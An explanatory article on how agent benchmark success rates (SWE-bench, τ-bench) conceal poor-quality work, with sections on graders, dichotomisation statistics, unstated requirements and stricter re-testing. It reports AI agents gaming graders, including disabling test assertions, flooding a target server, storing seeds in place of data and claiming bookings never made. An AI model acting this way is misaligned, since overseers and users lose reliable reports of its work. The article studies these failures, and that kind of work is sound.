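# How task completion metrics hide poor quality in AI agents' work

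## What an agent's success rate measures

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or searching a database, and adjusts to the results as it goes. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring procedure. They most often report the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent passes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls task completion a predominant measure of agents' overall performance, though one that gives limited insight into how they fail.

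A pass means the run met conditions that somebody wrote in advance, usually as a computer program. An agent can meet those conditions with clumsy work, or after breaking a rule its user cared about. Researchers have to measure separately how often this happens, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing how a pass is decided.

### How a benchmark run works

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) defines an agent by its loop of observing its surroundings, tracking the state of the task, deciding, acting, and adapting to the results. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no such loop. In practice, an agent consists of a language model and a harness (or scaffold), the software that shows the model its environment, carries out its commands and stores its progress.

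A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, and the harness can greatly affect the result. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own tools on a popular coding benchmark. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% for the same model with a different harness.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the other parts of a run. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent attempts it inside an environment, such as a copy of a software project or the database of an imaginary shop. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators often run several. Each attempt produces a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did, and leaves the environment in an end state. The transcript can contradict the end state, as when an agent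 writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

A grader then scores the attempt. Most agent benchmarks use an automated grader, a program that marks the attempt pass or fail without human judgement. It usually checks the end state and ignores most of the transcript. The success rate is the percentage of tasks passed, so an agent that passes 300 of 500 tasks has a success rate of 60%.

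### From a GitHub issue to "resolved"

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known coding benchmark. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss open-source code. Users report bugs there in "issues", contributors propose changes in "pull requests", and a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

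One of these tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from source code. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension misformatted sections headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The model being tested, SWE-Llama, received the text of the issue and the original versions of the files that the human fix changed. This made the task easier than it is for today's agents, which have to find the right files themselves. SWE-Llama's patch, a list of lines to add and remove, edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first.

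The grader applied the patch and ran tests that the model had not seen. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code. Others passed before the fix and should still pass after it, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A typical task has about 51 tests of this second kind. In the Sphinx case, one test generated documentation with the setting off, compared it with the expected text, and failed. SWE-bench counts a task as "resolved" only if every test passes, so this run scored 0. It would have scored 1 if the patch had looked up the setting, as the human fix does. The grader never compares a patch with the human one, so a quite different fix can also pass.

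In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. Anthropic reports that these scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified, citing tests that reject correct work and models that had seen the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which scores tasks in the same way, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

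### From a customer's request to a database check

Coding tasks come with tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. Customer service has no such tests, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built an equivalent in *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"). In this benchmark, an agent handles customer requests for a fictional shop or airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read or change the company's database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see.

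In one script, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. In that case, she prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04, and the exchange saves $41.64. A good run looks up the order, calculates both savings, tells her the amounts, gets her consent and files the return.

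When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks. It compares the final database with the single correct version, which here differs from the starting one by the return of that bottle to that credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the mark is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

An agent that files the right return but omits the second sum scores 0. Its tone and the order in which it looked things up don't affect the score. This scoring works only because Yao and colleagues wrote each script to allow one correct end state, running trial conversations and revising the wording until they found no more ambiguities.

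They wrote that a mark of 1 may be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation. For example, an agent that files Davis's return without asking her to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but still gets a 1.

The benchmark has also needed corrections. Princeton's leaderboard page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, made corrections in the 2026 version, which it describes in *𝜏³-Bench*. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, still reports some tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single right answer.

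### Why pass/fail scoring became standard

The most obvious reason to score agents automatically is cost. In 2024, a τ-bench shop conversation cost Yao and colleagues about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, and checking the result by comparing two databases added almost nothing. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to recruit four project maintainers and pay them by the hour to review 296 patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

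Automated graders are also more consistent than people. Except when a test is unstable, they give the same result for the same patch every time. When METR showed maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. This consistency is a good reason to prefer automated graders for comparing models over time, provided the harness also stays the same.

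Developers can also use success marks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, and a mark of 0 or 1 can serve directly as that reward. Yao and colleagues call their mark a "reward". *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking to a user, and tests the resulting agents on τ-bench, among other benchmarks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) grant that the average success rate is "a clean optimization target" but object that it obscures how an agent behaves. This is also a problem for training, because a model trained on such a mark gets no reward for improving at anything the grader ignores.

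Measuring only task completion was reasonable when agents were weak. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments resolved 1.96% of the tasks under realistic conditions, so hardly anyone needed to ask how readable the successful patches were. That question matters more now that scores have passed 80%.

### What the mark leaves out

Five properties of an agent's work matter to the person who uses it, but a pass does not measure them. Each property has its own kind of measure.

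| Property | What a pass can conceal | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality: how good the finished work is for the person who needs it | A bug fix that works but that colleagues will struggle to read | Experts accept or reject the work, or score it against a rubric (a written list of criteria) |
| Rule-keeping | A return that the customer never confirmed | The share of runs in which a human or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's conduct) finds no broken rule |
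| Repeatability | A success that the agent cannot reproduce the next day | pass^k, the chance that all of k runs of a task succeed |
| Cost | A pass at ten times the price of another agent's pass | Money, computing or waiting time per task |
| Repair | A draft that needs an hour of expert work before anyone can use it | Time to fix, the human time it takes to bring the work up to a usable standard |

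The quality of an outcome overlaps with how much repair the work needs, but the two can differ. One wrong total can make a financial report useless, even though correcting it takes a minute. A badly organised program may run well today and still need days of rewriting.

A success rate does not show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while a second has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both average 60%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always solves and leave the rest to people, but it could not divide the work this way with the second. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about predictable and random failure, and add that the average counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as equal failures.

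Cost is the easiest of the five to record, and some leaderboards list it. On Princeton's page for *TAU-bench Retail*, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini scored 43.48% for $6.80, and the agent listed just above it scored 51.30% for $28.66. Whether eight more points are worth four times the money depends on what a failure costs. Time also varies. In Sierra's 2026 tests, some models took nine times as long as others of similar accuracy.

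### Three ways a pass can mislead

People who complain that benchmark scores overstate what agents can do may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

The grader may accept wrong work, which is a false positive. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that only returned empty responses and ran it on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In some of the tasks, the customer requests something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies to the customer therefore gets the same mark as one that explains the rule. Zhu and colleagues attribute this problem to the design of the tasks. In SWE-bench they find the weakness in the tests, which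 can omit an unusual input on which a patch fails. The benchmarks' makers can fix these problems with better tasks and tests.

Graders also produce false negatives, failing work that is correct. In one SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI examined, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so valid fixes that use another name fail. Anthropic describes a model that failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A success rate can therefore be too low as well as too high, even as a measure of correctness alone.

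A different problem is that a patch can fix the bug and pass the tests but still be code the project wouldn't want to keep. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that models tended to solve the exact problem but did little to match the project's style, and warned that tests alone would not show whether code was efficient or readable. METR later found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed, some for bugs the tests had missed and others for code quality alone. More tests would have exposed the bugs, but only another kind of measure would have revealed the problems in patches that worked but were poorly written.

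The remaining problem is that an agent can game the grader. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. In at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified transcripts, models had passed the tests by disabling assertions, the lines in a program that raise an error when a result is wrong. In at least 4.8% of the transcripts from an internal security benchmark, models had crashed the target server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming" and distinguish it from "solution contamination", in which a model looks up the answer, for instance in a newer version of the same project.

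Their definition of cheating depends on what a model did to the measurement, so applying it requires reading the transcript but not deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. A faulty patch written in good faith that passes a weak test can receive the same mark as a patch that disables the check. The weak test needs strengthening, while the disabled check also raises the question of what the agent would do to other safeguards in its way.

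## What is lost when quality is reduced to pass or fail

A pass/fail mark discards information even when the agent is honest and the grader makes no mistakes. Two runs can both pass even if one is barely adequate and the other is excellent. This can distort a comparison between agents, as a simple model shows.

### A threshold on a scale

Suppose an ideal judge could give every run a quality score q from 0 to 100. A grader with threshold c marks the run 1 if q is at least c, and 0 otherwise. The success rate is then the share of runs that reach the threshold:

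success rate = P(q ≥ c)

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A scores 55 on seven and 45 on three, while Agent B scores 90 on six and 45 on four.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at c = 50 | 70% | 60% |
| Success rate at c = 80 | 0% | 60% |
| Mean quality | 52 | 72 |

A has the higher success rate at the lower threshold, although its passes are all mediocre and B's are all very good. If the threshold is raised to 80, A no longer passes any tasks, while B passes as many as before.

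Which agent is better depends on what the work is worth to its user. If everything above 50 is equally useful and everything below is worthless, A is better, and the success rate is the right statistic. If the value of the work rises steadily with its quality, B is much better, and the mean is the better guide. If we plot the success rate, as a fraction, against every threshold from 0 to 100, the area under the curve is the mean quality. For agent A, the curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 45 and at 0.7 from there to 55, so the area is 45 + 7 = 52. A benchmark reports a single point on this curve, often one that nobody chose deliberately. In SWE-bench, the threshold depends on what the project's own tests happen to check.

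### The cost of splitting a scale in two

Psychologists were arguing about this long before AI agents existed, because they often split people into "high" and "low" groups on a scale such as anxiety, a practice they call dichotomisation. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes four people on a scale, with A far below the dividing line, B just below it, C just above it and D far above it. After the split, B counts as identical to A and different from C, though B and C were the closest pair. The same happens to the two agents above. Scores of 45 and 55 get opposite marks, while 55 and 90 get the same one.

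Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out how much information this loses. Suppose the quality of runs correlates with something else, such as how satisfied users are, and that both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Replacing quality with a pass/fail mark multiplies the correlation by

e = h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. When half the runs pass, e is 0.798. The variance a measure explains goes with the square of its correlation, so the marks explain only 0.637 times as much of the variation in satisfaction as the full scores would. In Cohen's example, which has a true correlation of 0.30, 80 cases split in two have the same statistical power as 50 cases with their original scores.

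The loss grows as the pass threshold moves away from the middle of the quality distribution. With a threshold one standard deviation below the mean, about 84% of runs pass, and the pass/fail marks retain 44% of the explained variance. At one and a half standard deviations below, 93% pass and the marks retain 27%. If agents' quality is roughly bell-shaped, a benchmark therefore becomes less informative as pass rates climb past 80%.

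MacCallum and colleagues found in simulated data that splitting a measure into high and low made it less reliable. When they split a measure with a reliability of 0.80 (the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than error) at the median, its reliability fell to between about 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score. This contradicts researchers who defend such splits on the grounds that a crude measure can at least be trusted to separate high from low.

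Cohen calculated that a study needing 84 cases with full scores needs 133, or 58% more, when the scores are split at the mean. Benchmark designers can add the extra tasks because automated grading is cheap. They would also have to pay experts to produce full scores, whereas psychologists usually already have them and throw them away. But extra tasks only reduce random error, so with a thousand tasks instead of ten, and scores in the same proportions, agent A would still come out ahead of agent B at a threshold of 50.

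### Several requirements at once

Quality can rarely be measured on a single scale. A code change may have to work, include tests and documentation, follow the project's formatting and be easy to read. Suppose an agent meets each of these five requirements in 90% of its runs. How often it meets all five depends on whether the failures occur in the same runs.

Suppose an agent meets each of five requirements in 90% of runs, and one of them is that the code works. If the failures are independent, the agent meets all five in 59% of runs (0.9⁵). If they always occur together, it meets all five in 90%, because the same tenth of runs fails every requirement. If no two failures occur in the same run, it meets all five in 50%. A grader that checks only whether the code works gives a success rate of 90% in all three cases, which is respectively 31, 0 and 40 points above the share of runs that meet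 all five requirements.

The correlation between requirements therefore matters as much as the success rate. If agents that get the logic right also tend to write good documentation, tests are a good proxy for overall quality. The evidence is thin. METR's *Research Update*, a small study that preceded its work with maintainers, sorted the faults in 15 code changes by an early-2025 agent into five categories much like the ones above. Formatting and similar problems affected 75% of the changes that passed the tests and 73% of those that failed. For inadequate documentation, the figures were 75% and 89%. METR saw no strong link between passing the tests and avoiding the other faults. But only four changes passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the figures for passing changes.

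### Smooth progress that looks sudden

The same multiplication can distort trends. Take an agent whose five requirements are independent, and let each improve steadily from one version to the next:

| Runs that meet each requirement | Runs that meet all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the agent was almost useless for several versions and then took off.

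Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and that appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the usual metric gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

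accuracy ≈ p^L

so a smooth rise in p produces a sharp rise in accuracy when L is large. The formula treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is untrue, but the curves it gives resemble the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using arithmetic problems and four models of the GPT-3 family. The models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when scored by exact answers, but the same outputs improved gradually with model size when scored by the number of wrong digits. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

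Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at successive stages of training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams. It found that performance began to rise only once the models' prediction error had fallen below a certain level, and that this threshold remained under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained for the same task can split into a good group and a bad group, again under a continuous metric. A jump in all-or-nothing marks may therefore be real or may be produced by the marking, and only a graded measure of the same outputs can distinguish the two.

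A threshold can also hide progress or exaggerate it. If agent A raised its seven better scores from 55 to 79, its success rate would stay at 70% with a threshold of 50 and at 0% with a threshold of 80. One more point on each of those seven scores would then raise the success rate at the threshold of 80 from 0% to 70%. Forecasters who rely on time horizons face both problems, because researchers estimate time horizons from pass/fail marks.

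### A requirement nobody wrote down

The calculations so far assume that the grader measures the right thing, but too coarsely. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a case where the grader measured the wrong thing. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests, but it had stopped storing the data. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the case from a conference talk.

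*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Stoica's group in which agents repeatedly design, write and test a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, the number of requests the store could handle per second jumped sixfold. The benchmark производed its test values by a fixed formula from the key and a small number called a seed. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the agents' program kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value for each request. The program passed every check because the recalculated values were correct.

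Storing seeds instead of full values could save a lot of memory. One specification in Liu and colleagues' paper calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB of data, on a memory budget of 8 GB. The seeds would take up 4 GB. But this method works only for values that follow the formula, and a customer's messages or medical records don't.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the case to distinguish two problems. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Here, nobody had written that a database must store whatever its users give it. The model gap is the difference between the test conditions and the real world ("model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model). The benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. Closing one gap would not have closed the other, because less predictable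 test values would not add the missing requirement to the specification, and adding that requirement would not make the test values realistic.

A finer scale would not have helped either, because speed, the measure that rose sixfold, was already measured on a graded scale. Scores recover the information that a pass/fail threshold discards, but they don't cover a requirement that was left out of the scoring.

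More careful specifications help, up to a point. Liu and colleagues asked for a database with an "8 GB memory budget" and got one that used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. A human engineer would have left some room without being told. When they added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such expectations in advance, because people often discover what they want only when they see something go wrong. In their example, a manager realises only after an agent has issued its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval.

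### Whether training widens the gap

The database agent found its shortcut by revising one program against one set of tests. Training could have a similar effect on a model's general habits. If developers reward only passes, qualities that the grader ignores would improve only as a side effect, and so more slowly. Success rates would then overstate the quality of agents' work more with each generation of models. METR's *Research Update* raises this possibility. A stronger version of the argument is that the neglected qualities get worse because models sacrifice them for the reward.

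To test this argument, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, reward some copies only for passing tests and others for readable code as well, and have independent reviewers judge the results. If the argument is right, the copies trained on tests alone will gain more in correctness than in readability, and the broader reward will narrow the difference. Equal gains in both qualities under either reward would be evidence against it. So would experts' acceptance of agents' work rising as fast as success rates over the long run. METR also notes that LLM judges could become good enough to provide rewards for the softer qualities. The argument could then be right about past training but no longer matter for future models.

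*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) comes close to this design. Its experiments trained several copies of a coding agent from the same starting point and tested them on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rewarding only correct fixes raised the success rate from 35.2% to 39.6%, but the agent's precision at verifying code barely moved, from 26.8 to 28.5. With an added reward for verification, precision reached 38.4 and the success rate reached 40.7%. This supports the milder version of the argument but not the stronger one, since the unrewarded skill did not decline. A program can score verification, so the result may not carry over to readability.

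*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, found no well-documented study that rewarded a model for readable or maintainable code and then measured the result with independent instruments.

Comparisons between existing models are weaker evidence for the argument. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models of different sizes and found that larger ones wrote correct code more often, but their code was not necessarily more maintainable. METR found signs that maintainers' acceptance of agents' patches is rising more slowly than benchmark scores, though it is less confident in this than in its main result. Models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so neither comparison can show that the rewards are responsible.

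Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points without teaching small models to write worse code. Zhang trained the models on 250 programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which the weak tests had rewarded code that the stronger tests rejected, and found that the code was actually wrong in nearly half of them. Yet on new tasks the two groups finished only 0.2 percentage points apart. The share of wrongly rewarded code did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same errors.

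Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and were trained for only 400 steps on short problems. The experiment also tested errors in checking correctness, not qualities that nobody checks. Still, it shows that a flawed reward does not always corrupt what a model learns. The mild version of the optimisation argument is plausible but so far unproven for the qualities people worry about most, and the strong version has little evidence to support it.

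### Where pass or fail is the right mark

Some requirements have a real threshold, and for these a pass/fail mark discards nothing that matters. If a customer is owed $54.04, a refund of $54.03 is wrong, and a bank account number has to be right in every digit. A proof either follows from its axioms or contains a gap. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which is faulty unless it returns the correct sum for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

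Critics of dichotomisation reluctantly accept that it is sometimes justified. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts a split when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear, and a payment that is worthless unless exact is an extreme case of nonlinearity. Cohen concedes that step functions are an exception to his results, although he would still rather keep the full scores and model the step. MacCallum and colleagues accept that it can make sense to divide people into smokers and non-smokers, because so many people smoke no cigarettes, but point out that the split loses all the differences among smokers.

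Graded scores also have faults. They usually depend on judgement, and METR describes its own estimates of how long a person would need to fix an agent's work as very rough and subjective. Averages also let strengths make up for fatal errors. If a payment agent scores 100 for each of politeness, speed, formatting and record-keeping, but 0 for sending the money to the right person, its average is still 80. τ-bench avoids this by multiplying its checks together, and some rubrics avoid it with blockers, which are criteria the work must meet to pass at all.

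Models can exploit graded scores too. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes models that were rewarded for code quality alone and learned to produce empty programs or programs containing only comments, which contain no bad code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), another systematic review, reports that combining the quality score with a pass/fail reward based on tests reduced the problem.

Formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, is the best case for pass-or-fail grading. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that tests cover only a fraction of possible inputs and a learned scoring model only approximates correctness, whereas a proof covers every input. But the proof applies only to the property in the specification. An adder circuit proved to return every sum correctly may still be too slow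 or use too much power.

The same problem arises in mathematics. Lorica describes a comparison between a written OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, and a version translated for Lean, a program that checks proofs. At one point the Lean version assumed more than the written proof, so it established a weaker result. Lean had accepted a somewhat different argument, though the comparison did not find the written proof wrong. Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant.

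## Passed work re-examined with stronger tests and code analysis

Researchers can look for flaws that the original tests missed by checking passed work again more strictly. SWE-bench suits this because most developers who enter its leaderboard publish their agents' patches. Researchers can rerun those patches against extra tests, or scan them with programs that look for badly written code, without paying for new agent runs.

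*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out in an audit of 33 studies that if a patch must pass every test, adding tests can only lower the number of patches that pass. But a new test may also be wrong, so someone still has to decide which new rejections are correct.

### Tests that the benchmark skips

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which are the ones most likely to concern the bug. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every test file in each project on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They ignored formatting tests and discarded unstable ones. Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) failed. Counting these as failures lowers the agents' success rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, and the highest rate falls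 from 62.2% to 57.0%.

One of these patches was meant to make Django, a framework for building websites, save users' session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. The agent's patch passed the tests in the changed files but failed a test elsewhere that checked the function for reading the older format. The patch had apparently written data that Django could not read back.

### Writing new tests

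Existing tests often don't cover the case that a patch gets wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. The model used the issue, the project's code and the original tests to determine where a new test belonged, then wrote it. When the human fix and an agent's patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers examined both and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

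One task was to fix a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a program for drawing charts, so that it could handle missing data. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from the x and y lists separately. The patch passed the original test, which covered only points that lacked both values. But when only an x value was missing, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error, so the patch failed the new test.

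Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Of these, 23 were in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, which shares some tasks with Lite. On those tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of the 599 passing patches on Lite were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 on Verified.

They also found that SWE-bench's log reader, which extracts test results for grading, misidentified tests whose log entries ran over two lines. Correcting it overturned 64 passes on Lite and 79 on Verified. With both corrections, Yu and colleagues counted 345 wrongly labelled passes, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Nearly half of those on Verified were found only by correcting the log reader, so they are not evidence of how thorough the tests were.

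Scores changed little because the great majority of recorded passes held up. On Verified, the leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. Across the two leaderboards, 29 of 89 entries changed rank, many of them separated by a point or less. The method can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and a single model wrote the new tests, so it probably missed some tasks whose original tests were weak.

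### Comparing a patch with the human fix

Writing a test requires knowing the correct result. Differential testing avoids this by running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for a difference. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that compares a project containing an agent's patch with the same project containing the human fix.

PatchDiff runs the existing tests on both versions and records which functions call the changed code. It picks up to ten of these functions, choosing those closest to the change. For each function, it gives a language model the two patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that one version will pass and the other will fail. It runs each proposed test 20 times on both versions and keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

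In one task, SymPy, a program for algebra, wrongly gave an "imaginary coordinates" error when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent's patch also removed the error, but it did so by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff produced a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The version with the human fix correctly raises an error, while the agent's version creates the point.

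PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full set of developers' tests had caught only 45 of these. Wang and colleagues then inspected a sample of 77. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

A difference isn't always an error, because a generated test may use an input that the program was never meant to handle, or the human fix may include a change unrelated to the issue. Most often, the issue doesn't specify what should happen. One undecided case involved matplotlib, another charting program, which crashed when users saved a figure because one part of it, the canvas, could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas out when saving and kept it empty when the figure was loaded again, while the human fix made it available after loading. The user asked only for the crash to stop, and both patches do that.

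Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all the passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They base this on the 22 wrong patches in the sample and 23 others that only the developers' tests had caught. The estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, and six fixed only part of the bug. Eight went wrong because of changes that the human fix didn't make. This suggests that changes beyond the request are an easy warning sign for reviewers to check first.

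A company could not use PatchDiff to check its agent's new patches because, as Wu and colleagues note, an unresolved issue has no human fix to compare them with.

### Tests that reject correct work

Stricter tests can also fail good patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human-written fix. They revised or removed these, and the remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

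Developers' own tests have the same fault, because they were written to check one particular change. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed such tests among the problems the new subset was meant to solve, but many remained. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that nobody had asked for.

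One example of unrequested functionality comes from SymPy. A pull request fixed three bugs in the same function, and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

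Overly strict tests also reward models for remembering the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that solved the problem from the description alone would probably have failed the tests.

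SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, can fail correct fixes and pass incomplete ones. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and software engineers found 249. Some had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out a requirement. Others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which was the problem the engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark.

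The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are too weak or because the models guess or remember requirements that the tasks don't state.

A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives two examples of flawed tests. In one task, the pull request had adjusted existing tests to fit code whose name or type had changed but added none for the new behaviour. In another, the project's "is not one of" operator had wrongly worked like "is one of", and the tests preserved the mistake. They require the program to return false for "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", so a correct solution fails.

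To see how the two kinds of error combine, suppose that a share t of an agent's work is correct, and that the grader accepts a share a of the wrong work and rejects a share b of the correct work. Then

success rate = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misjudge agents' work. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks from the benchmark and had an LLM judge decide whether the patches really worked. The tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. At these rates, an agent whose work is correct 60% of the time would score 49%, and about 7% of its passes would be wrong. The score would overstate an agent's ability only if less than about 26% of its work were correct.

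The estimate is rough, since it rests on 30 tasks and an LLM judge, and Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The studies of SWE-bench report very different shares of faulty patches, partly because they take the share of different things.

| Result | Patches examined | What the researchers counted |
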